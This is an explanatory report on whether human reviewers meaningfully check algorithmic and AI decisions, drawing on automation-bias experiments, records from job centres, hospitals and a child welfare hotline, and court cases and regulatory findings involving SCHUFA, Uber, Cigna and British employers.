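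Lower caseloads give officers time to check, but researchers have not settled how much this reduces automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Extra time should help an officer who has only 72 seconds to read bank statements, but it will not help one who has no relevant facts to consult.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. These are opinions from four workshops, not measurements of accuracy, but they suggest that a bank could make the job more bearable by directing officers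 to certain files. It would still need to check the other files at random, since a model can be confidently wrong about them.

The participants also wanted to contribute meaningfully to the process. A bank might respond by letting officers adjust the model's settings, but that could increase automation bias. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes research in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow its advice, whether or not the advice was right.

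### A second reviewer

The workshop participants also wanted to exchange views with other reviewers. Discussion may help people learn, but some evidence supports keeping judgements separate, as the EDPS suggests. Kokje and colleagues cite face-recognition research in which combining separate human and algorithmic judgements was more accurate than using either alone. In one study, combining the judgements of one trained examiner and an algorithm gave perfect accuracy. The researchers combined the judgements afterwards, so nobody had to resist the algorithm's advice.

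A second loan officer is a different case, and the result depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose that each officer corrects 40% of the model's wrong decisions and spoils 5% of its right ones, like the officer in the earlier calculation, and that their mistakes are independent. For 1,000 decisions with 100 model errors:

| Rule | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
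|---|---|---|---|
| One officer reviews | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Either of two officers can overrule the model | 64 | 88 | 124 |
| Both officers must agree to overrule it | 16 | 2 | 86 |

If either officer can overrule the model, the bank catches the most model errors but also ends up with the most errors overall. Requiring both officers to agree before overruling it leaves the fewest errors overall. This adds little work, because the second officer needs to read only the 85 files that the first would overrule. But 84 of the model's 100 original errors then stand, including wrongful refusals. In practice the officers' mistakes would overlap, since a misleading file can mislead both.

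### Planted errors

*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, one of the tests that the EDPS describes, and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a bank that planted only obviously wrong recommendations would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

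Under the earlier condition for review to help, a reviewer with those rates who acted on every disagreement would reduce total errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

The experts did not always act on the problems they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the instances with a planted error and 17% of those without one. A bank should therefore record its officers' decisions as well as any doubts they express. *EduPanel* shows that planted errors can measure vigilance, but it did not test whether they also improve it.

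### A procedure for a lender

These experiments suggest how a bank could find out whether review works for its own model and staff. They do not point to any single measure that it could adopt and then stop checking. Each step below is marked as resting on evidence or inference.

1. **Record decisions made before the officer sees the model's output.** Each month, the bank takes two random samples of 200 files. In one, the software hides the recommendation until the officer has entered a decision and a short reason, then reveals it and lets the officer change the decision. The officer handles the other sample as usual. Evidence supports testing this design, though its benefits have been uneven. The sample size is an inference.

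2. **Find out which decisions were right.** An experienced underwriter judges all 400 files without seeing the recommendation or the officer's decision. At five minutes each, this takes about 33 hours a month, so a small lender might use fewer files. Repayment records cannot replace this work, because an applicant whom the bank refused has no loan to repay. This step is an inference, and the underwriter will sometimes be wrong.

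3. **Plant test cases.** The bank adds invented applicants with wrong recommendations, including both refusals and approvals, and both obvious and subtle errors. It keeps them rare, so that officers do not become unusually suspicious. Evidence supports using planted errors to measure detection and varying their size. Keeping them rare is an inference from the artificially high error rates in most experiments.

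4. **Measure both error rates.** For every file, the bank records whether the model was right and whether the officer followed it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses the same four categories: following right advice, overriding wrong advice, following wrong advice and overriding right advice. Evidence supports measuring all four, since several studies found that a measure changed both kinds of error.

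5. **Change the process if review does not help, then test again.** If officers miss errors, the bank could try answering first, explanations that they can check quickly, or more time. If they spoil right decisions, it could show them those cases or ask a second officer to confirm overrides. If they notice errors but let them stand, it should look at their authority and at how much work an override takes. It should assign files at random to the old and new processes, so that it can compare them fairly. The choice of remedy for each problem is mostly an inference.

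6. **Stop relying on the review if it still does not help.** The bank could have officers decide without the model if they do better alone, or move them to appeals and monitoring if the model does better. The arithmetic supports this step, but the choice of replacement is an inference. In the EU or UK, decisions without meaningful human involvement would also bring the legal duties that apply to automated ones.

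The bank needs more data on right recommendations than it might expect. If its model is wrong 10% of the time, there are nine right recommendations for every wrong one, so for each percentage point of right recommendations that officers wrongly overrule, they must correct at least nine percentage points of the wrong ones to break even. Suppose officers overrule 9 of the 180 right recommendations in a month's ordinary sample, or 5%. The true rate could plausibly be 3% or 8%. At 3%, review helps if officers catch more than 27% of the model's errors, but at 8% they would have to catch more than 72%. The bank could not tell from one month's figures whether an officer who catches 40% is helping. After a year, it would have about 2,160 right recommendations in the ordinary sample, enough to narrow the likely overrule rate to between 4% and 6%, and the required catch rate to between 36% and 54%.

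## What records and trials of working systems show

Records from job centres, hospitals and a child welfare hotline show how people handle real cases over months or years, which short experiments cannot do. But researchers did not plant the errors in these cases, so they need another way to tell which outputs were wrong.

### What an override rate can show

A low override rate may reflect a good system or inattentive reviewers. To tell which, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, compares the override rate with the system's measured error rate. By its reasoning, an operator who never overrides a system that sometimes makes mistakes is not reviewing its output.

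The comparison also sets a ceiling on what reviewers can have achieved, because each override corrects at most one error:

share of errors corrected ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If a bank's model gets 10% of applications wrong and its officers override 2% of its decisions, they correct at most a fifth of the errors. The override rate does not show how many overrides were right, as with the two loan officers who each overrode 85 decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends looking at correction rates together with reviewers' reasons and the time they spend, and reading individual cases closely.

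### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, every Polish job centre had to use the software in the Dutch regulator's example. It sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, describe it as a simple points score rather than machine learning. Each answer to a 24-question form was worth between 0 and 8 points, and anyone who scored more than 59 went into the third profile. In practice, the 300,000 to 400,000 people a year in that profile had no access to most training and employment programmes.

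The counsellor who ran the interview could change the profile. According to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, counsellors did so in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had done it at least once. The figures do not show which profile each person should have had, so the error rate is unknown. The formula still gives a ceiling for any error rate one assumes:

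| If the software was wrong in | Counsellors corrected at most |
|---|---|
| 1% of cases | 58% of the errors |
| 2% of cases | 29% of the errors |
| 5% of cases | 12% of the errors |
| 10% of cases | 6% of the errors |

The lower rows are more plausible. The form listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work but omitted homelessness and criminal records. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 80% of local job centres wanted the system changed and that the national audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

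Counsellors had little time to disagree with the software. In December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds per question. Counsellors also had to justify in writing any change they made. AlgorithmWatch attributes the few overrides mainly to lack of time and partly to fear of supervisors, so the low rate does not measure automation bias. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same software, argues that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected the effects of policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

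The override rate also leaves out much of what the counsellors decided. They asked questions without showing the possible answers, then ticked the answer they thought fitted best. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if it seemed to be hygiene. A bank's records could have the same gap, because an officer who enters an applicant's income can change the model's recommendation without overriding it.

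### A child welfare hotline in Allegheny County

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with their software far more often. They take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each case, meaning that the county should investigate it. In August 2016, the county introduced a model that scores most cases from 1 to 20, using records such as earlier contact with child welfare services. If the model predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but staff can still screen it out if a supervisor approves.

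A technical fault then created something close to an experiment. Some of the model's inputs wrongly came through as zero, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low, though most were right or nearly right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with recalculated ones. Its data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the model came into use.

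Staff noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only around 30% of the others. They did less well with scores that were too high. They screened in 57% of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, only slightly below the 66% for all cases with that label. Among cases with lower scores, there was no clear sign that staff noticed when the score overstated the risk.

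"Wrong" here means different from the recalculated score, which is also only a prediction. The county did not expect staff to follow even a correct score in every case, because the call might give them good reason not to. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also looked at what happened after the investigations. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were understated, compared with 15% of the others. A social worker's decision is a judgement rather than proof that a child was in danger, and there was no such decision for the families whom staff screened out. Still, the difference suggests that staff were responding to real signs of risk.

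Unlike the Polish counsellors, these staff had information from the call, could look up the correct records behind a faulty score, and had learned to make these decisions before the model existed. The researchers could not test which of these advantages mattered most. They also ask whether people who started the job after the model was introduced would do as well.

### Medication alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software may warn about an allergy, a dangerous combination or too high a dose. The software is checking the doctor's decision, so an override means that the doctor keeps the original prescription. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors judged the overrides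 against patients' records and published guidelines. Their verdicts varied widely, even for the same kind of alert:

| Kind of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The clearest evidence of under-reliance comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. Over three years, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts about drugs that may be unsafe for people with poor kidney function. The researchers examined 289 of these overrides and considered only 85 (29.4%) appropriate. If that sample was typical, prescribers wrongly overrode more than half of the alerts.

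Doctors are right to ignore some other alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, which used data from 2019 and 2020, only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the share among all alerts may have been higher. Within that sample, though, a doctor could have dismissed 92% of the alerts without making a mistake.

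An override may not mean that the doctor disagrees. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. These doctors had apparently accepted the warning and prescribed the drug anyway, though the reason they gave does not prove that anyone monitored the patient.

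Frequent irrelevant alerts can also cause the alert fatigue that Singapore's IMDA warns about. In the review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies of patient harm reported more of it with inappropriate overrides of alerts. A bank that adds warnings to its loan officers' screens could have the same problem if most of the warnings are false.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and helped them look for cancers.

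To measure accuracy, the researchers counted the cancers found at screening and the "interval cancers" that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of these cancers at screening, and those without it found 73.8%. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

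Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but chance could explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, just within the researchers' preset limit of a 20% increase. Automation bias could lead to more interval cancers, because a radiologist who trusts the AI too much may miss a cancer that it failed to mark. The result makes a large overall increase in such misses unlikely.

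The extra cancers found with AI are harder to interpret. The published rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. But only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, with about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

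The trial compared two ways of organising screening. The AI changed both how many people read a mammogram and what they saw, so the trial did not isolate automation bias. It therefore does not contradict the 2023 mammography experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled many radiologists. Radiologists who are easily misled could still find more cancers with AI if its mistakes are rare enough.

The trial supports the division of work it tested, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram and the AI selected those that needed a second reader. A bank could similarly have one officer read every application and a second officer read those the model rates most doubtful. This is safer than letting the model decide which applications no person will read, but the bank would have to test it on its own decisions.

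How much human work such sorting saves depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A bank choosing between two about equally accurate models should also compare how much review each one needs.

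### Colonoscopy after regular use of AI

People who rely on AI may become worse at finding what it misses. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). The AI marks possible polyps on a screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before and after its introduction.

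Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for this six-percentage-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

On days with AI, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3%, slightly lower than before the doctors had AI, although that difference was not statistically significant. A clinic that compared only its days with and without AI would have missed this and concluded that the AI helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in the same way, because doctors in the comparison group had become used to working with it.

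The study does not prove that AI caused the fall. It compared different patients, and its main measure was how often doctors found adenomas, not how many they missed. The clinics also became much busier after Poland suspended a screening programme and they took more patients from waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one. Hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

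Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different study of AI in colonoscopy, calls that study's findings a "reassuring signal".

Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have paid less attention on days when no marks appeared on the screen. Inattention would probably be easier to reverse than a lost skill. Either explanation would give employers a reason to check how well reviewers work without AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without AI as well as unaided tests like those the EDPS suggests.

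### What businesses say about human review

Surveys cover a wider range of businesses, but they record what people say about their reviews, not how well those reviews work. NAVEX, a company that sells compliance software, asked people in Japan how often they check that AI output is ethically appropriate when they use it for work. 22% said they always did, 21.7% rarely did and 12.1% never did. The rest checked in many cases or checked only some parts. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so they may check less often than they say. The question was about ethics, though, and the same people may check facts more often.

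These habits matter beyond a few large companies. In a March 2026 survey of 10,312 Japanese businesses, 34.5% used generative AI and many worried about its accuracy, according to Kyodo News' *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers* (2026).

Stated policies can sound much more reassuring. A case study from NICT, a Japanese government research institute, describes an organisation with mandatory training, external AI ethics committees and human review of AI results before use. If reviewers find an error, they usually change the prompt or add instructions and run the AI again. This is sensible, but its value depends on how many errors the reviewers notice.

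Surveys elsewhere suggest that managers are more confident that they can override AI than that their staff can use it well. In PwC's *Human oversight*, 92% of IT leaders were highly confident that they could override AI outputs, but only 23% were completely confident that their workforce understood AI's limitations. Zapier, which sells automation software, found that 26% of executives had people approve every AI action they could feasibly review, while 15% let AI tasks run without human approval. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject.

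*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

The same paper cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, which comes closer to measuring practice than an opinion survey does. Of these systems, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. These figures indicate how often people had a chance to catch mistakes, but not how many they caught.

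A more useful survey would ask each business for its system's error rate, its reviewers' override rate and the results of its latest test with planted errors. The first two figures would be enough to calculate the ceiling used for the Polish job centres. A business that could not supply them would have little basis for telling customers that its human review works.

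## Court cases and investigations into whether a person really decided

Courts and regulators can ask a company for evidence that customers rarely see of what its reviewers did. They have done so in disputes over credit scores in Germany, Uber and Ola drivers in the Netherlands, health insurance in the United States and recruitment in the United Kingdom.

These cases are not a representative sample. Most people rejected by software never sue, often because they do not know software was involved. A union and a data-rights group supported the drivers, and the American insurance case followed an investigation by journalists. The cases can show what evidence persuades an authority, but not how often human review is only nominal.

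### A credit score as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

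The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The CJEU ruled in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that it is, if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend.

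They reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. They also reasoned that the score affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not explain it, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated it. The woman in the loan example would have the same problem if her bank bought its scores, because an officer who had received only a number could not tell her that a hospital bill had lowered it.

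The judgment does not describe what any loan officer did with OQ's application, but Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads it as covering banks whose employees took part but followed the scores almost every time. Careful officers might agree with reliable scores just as often, so such a bank would need other evidence that its officers had assessed applications themselves. For example, if it lent to 30 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants, the officers' notes might show that those 30 had supplied facts the score left out.

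For firms that supply scores, Article 22 therefore prohibits the scoring unless one of its exceptions applies. The contract exception fits these firms poorly because a loan applicant normally has a contract with the lender, not the scoring agency. German law might authorise the scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted this because the relevant statute covers the use of a score, not its production. The CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden, where, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the court had to establish whether the score determined OQ's refusal, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA met the other requirements.

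A supplier's legal position therefore depends partly on how its customers use its scores. A score could count as an automated decision if a bank always follows it, but not if the bank treats it as one factor among several. A cautious supplier would ask its customers how often they lend to people with low scores. If the supplier had to provide human intervention, its employee could correct the score, but only the bank could grant the loan. The same reasoning might apply to a company that sells rankings of job applicants, if employers follow them closely.

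### Uber's fraud reviewers

Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal. The drivers argued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European base, that software had in effect dismissed them.

According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience. Uber also said that two of the team's employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention.

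The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court found Uber had not shown that the review by its risk team in Kraków was more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or numbers of drivers whose cases the team had decided after contacting and speaking with them. The court therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), which had a barrister in the case.

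The district court had relied on Uber's description of its procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that people had carried it out. Requiring two employees to agree means one doubtful employee can save a driver's account, but the second employee adds no protection if both routinely accept the software's output.

Uber would have had a stronger case with figures. If its software had flagged 200 drivers in a month, and the team had spoken to 150 of them and cleared 60, those figures would have shown that the team's work changed results, though not that the other 140 had committed fraud. Speaking to drivers matters because a driver may have an explanation that is missing from the data, like the warehouse employee with the dentist's appointment in the Dutch regulator's draft guidance.

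The appeal court ruled on two related cases the same day, both about drivers' access to their data. Six drivers had sued Uber and three had sued Ola, another ride-hailing company. The Ola drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the allocation of journeys, according to WageIndicator's summary of the case. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights* reports that, across the three judgments, the court found that several processes met the legal test for automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud.

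The drivers did not immediately get an explanation after winning their appeal. The appeal court had rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold relevant information, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

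The Dutch data protection regulator has since fined Uber nearly €825 million, more than 1,400 times that amount. In its announcement *Automated decisions*, the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, says that some deactivations involved no human intervention. They included temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. Because the Dutch regulator found no human review in those cases, it did not have to judge the quality of one.

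Uber also faces a collective action over pay and the allocation of rides. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim, the foundation alleges that Uber's software sets pay and allocates rides without human intervention. It cites a preliminary estimate by the economic consultancy Oxera that 48% of the Dutch drivers studied now earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These are one side's figures. A person could hardly approve each ride quickly enough for waiting passengers, so Uber's defence may depend more on Article 22's exceptions than on showing that people review the decisions. The foundation argues that no exception applies.

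### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

Cigna, an American health insurer, has used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checks whether Cigna's policies cover the treatment for the diagnosis code on the claim. If they do not, it sends the claim to one of Cigna's doctors, called medical directors, who can approve a denial.

Customers sued Cigna in July 2023, after the news organisation ProPublica reported on its claims process. They allege that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each and never opening patients' files. At that speed, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. According to Courthouse News, ProPublica also reported that one doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the alleged speed.

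An average of 1.2 seconds per claim could include claims that no doctor looked at. The customers say that doctors denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands. A doctor who read four files in a batch of 1,000 for five minutes each and ignored the other 996 would also average 1.2 seconds per claim.

Cigna calls the figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side set out its position. It says medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. It also says they would reverse a denial on appeal if someone showed that the treatment was necessary. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

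This defence is partly reasonable, because if a policy plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may need only seconds to confirm that the codes match the exclusion. But a doctor who sees only the codes and the policy cannot find a reason for the test that is recorded in the patient's notes, and an appeal can correct that mistake only if the patient files one.

The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (31 March 2025). Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, Judge Dale Drozd had to assume that the Cigna customers' factual allegations were true. Under their insurance plans, a medical director was to determine whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had done this because doctors used the system. Drozd replied that the plans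 did not allow for an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duties in running the plans, and one under California's unfair competition law, to continue.

The ruling depends on what these plans promised, not on a general American right to a human decision. A plan that promised only that "Cigna" would assess claims might have led to a different result.

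Cigna also won several points. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the customers had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the treatments. He also found that three of the six named customers could not sue over PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that patients denied through PxDx receive a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for those three. The customers suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they offered no evidence of this.

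According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), another named customer left the case in August 2026, leaving two. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the customers to ask for permission to sue on behalf of a wider class, and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. The trial is set for 30 November 2027. The 1.2-second figure remains an allegation until a court weighs the evidence.

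### Thirty-seven British employers

Most employers in the recruitment enquiry by the ICO, the UK regulator, also believed that people made their decisions. *Recruitment rewired* reports what the ICO learned from these employers between March 2025 and January 2026. They took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that the work was not an audit or investigation.

The ICO contacted 37 employers, meeting 16 by video and corresponding with 21, according to the *Introduction* to its report. It concluded that 16 of the 37, or 43%, were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates. That share does not apply to British employers in general, because the ICO had looked for employers likely to use automated recruitment. It did this partly through case studies on software suppliers' websites, then searched the employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions.

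Employers typically required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a screen and select by hand who would go through. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of people near the bottom. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone and can see every candidate's answers, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated decisions.

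This habit corrects errors in only one direction. A manager who reads the answers will probably notice when the software has given a weak candidate a green mark, but nobody will notice when it has given a strong candidate a red one. The review therefore saves the employer from interviewing weak candidates but does little for the people the software wrongly rejects.

The number of applications helps to explain the habit. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that received about 10,000 applications for 100 early-career jobs. Reading each one for five minutes would take a full-time recruiter 833 hours, or about 22 weeks. The ICO observed a tension between efficient hiring and real human involvement in each decision, most noticeably when employers rejected people. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals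 said they automated rejections entirely.

The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* includes a case much like that of the company with 600 applicants. Software ranks the candidates, managers interview those at the top, and a manager rejects the rest by hand without considering every application. The ICO counts those rejections as automated decisions, but not decisions based on a face-to-face interview.

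The ICO told employers they could either arrange meaningful human involvement for every candidate at every stage, or accept that the software decides and provide the legal safeguards. Many employers lacked these safeguards because they did not think they needed them, although many already had ordinary procedures for challenging a hiring decision. The ICO also asked software developers to review how they design and market their tools.

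All 16 employers agreed to act on the recommendations, and the ICO asked them for evidence that they had. The ICO did not name the employers. It also did not study what happened to candidates, so its findings do not show how many good applicants the tools rejected.

### What counted as evidence

The same kinds of evidence recur, although no case covers all of them equally well:

| Evidence | SCHUFA | Uber deactivations | Cigna | UK recruitment |
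|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Not at issue | No figure reported | 1.2 seconds alleged, which Cigna disputes | A glance at low scorers in the case study |
| Access to the facts | Banks generally do not know how the agency calculates the score | Uber described an investigation but did not show that reviewers spoke to drivers | Codes and policies, according to Cigna; files never opened, according to customers | Answers available but often unread |
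| Authority | Banks could lend despite a low score | Two employees had to agree to deactivate | Doctors had to approve a denial | Managers selected candidates by hand |
| Training | Not at issue | A "specialised" team, according to Uber | Doctors | In the case study, training to review every score |
| Changed outcomes | Low scores nearly always led to refusal | No examples or numbers | Reversals on appeal, according to Cigna | Not studied |

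In all four cases, people had the authority on paper to reach a different result, but that did not settle whether they had really decided. Neither did their training, since the British manager ignored it and Cigna's medical directors are doctors. Many of the guidelines and laws described earlier call for authority and competence, which a company can establish with a job description and a certificate. The courts and investigators focused more on what reviewers had read and done.

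The side that lacked records tended to lose. Uber had to demonstrate that it complied with the GDPR, but it could not show the appeal court that its team's review had been real. In the American case, the customers had to show that PxDx had affected them, and three of them could not rebut Cigna's evidence about its letters. A rejected loan applicant would probably face the same difficulty in any country where she had to prove how the bank handled her file.

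Records of changed outcomes are useful, but a company could manufacture them. A bank that knew a regulator would count overrides could tell its officers to reverse 3% of refusals, and they might choose the files almost at random. The officer's reason for each reversal, and the document that supports it, would be much harder to fake.

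## Arguments about whether a human reviewer is the right safeguard

Uber lost its appeal in Amsterdam because it could not show that its reviewers had done real work. Some critics would object to human review even if Uber had shown this. They argue that people are bad at checking machines, and that assigning a reviewer mainly protects the company.

### What a person can add

A model works only from the data it receives, but a loan officer can phone the woman, learn that the hospital bill was a single payment and that she starts a better-paid job on Monday, and ask to see the contract. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline may have spotted so many understated risk scores because they had heard the calls.

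Rules also fail people whose circumstances their writers did not foresee. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and sets out the old argument for discretion behind them, which is that an official who can depart from a rule can treat an unusual case fairly. A scoring model has much the same weakness as rules do, because it treats each applicant like past applicants with similar records.

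A reviewer may have reason to show mercy even when a model's prediction is accurate. Suppose an applicant missed three payments while nursing a dying parent. The model may accurately predict that such applicants default more often, and the officer may still be right to lend. In that case, the officer has decided that the bank should take the risk, rather than corrected an error. But an officer who is free to show mercy can also show it only to people they like. In one of the Dutch experiments, participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance about a teacher when the teacher was from a stereotyped minority. A bank that allows exceptions should therefore keep track of who gets them.

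A person can also answer for the result. The officer can give the woman reasons, listen to her reply, admit a mistake and correct it. If the officer was careless, the bank can discipline them, which would make no sense with a model.

### Accuracy and the right to a hearing

Only some of these arguments depend on review making decisions more accurate. In the earlier loan calculation, the officer's review raised the number of errors from 100 to 105. The bank should stop the review if accuracy is the only reason for it, but the extra errors may be acceptable if applicants are owed a person's judgement.

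The GDPR and the UK's new rules give people a right to human intervention after certain automated decisions, whether or not the reviewer is more accurate than the model. Experiments on automation bias therefore cannot settle whether the right is justified. Its defenders can argue that few people would want a statistical model to replace criminal trials, even if it predicted guilt more reliably than a jury, because a defendant should be able to put a case to someone who can understand it. The same argument applies to a loan refusal, but less strongly, because a refusal is much less serious than a conviction.

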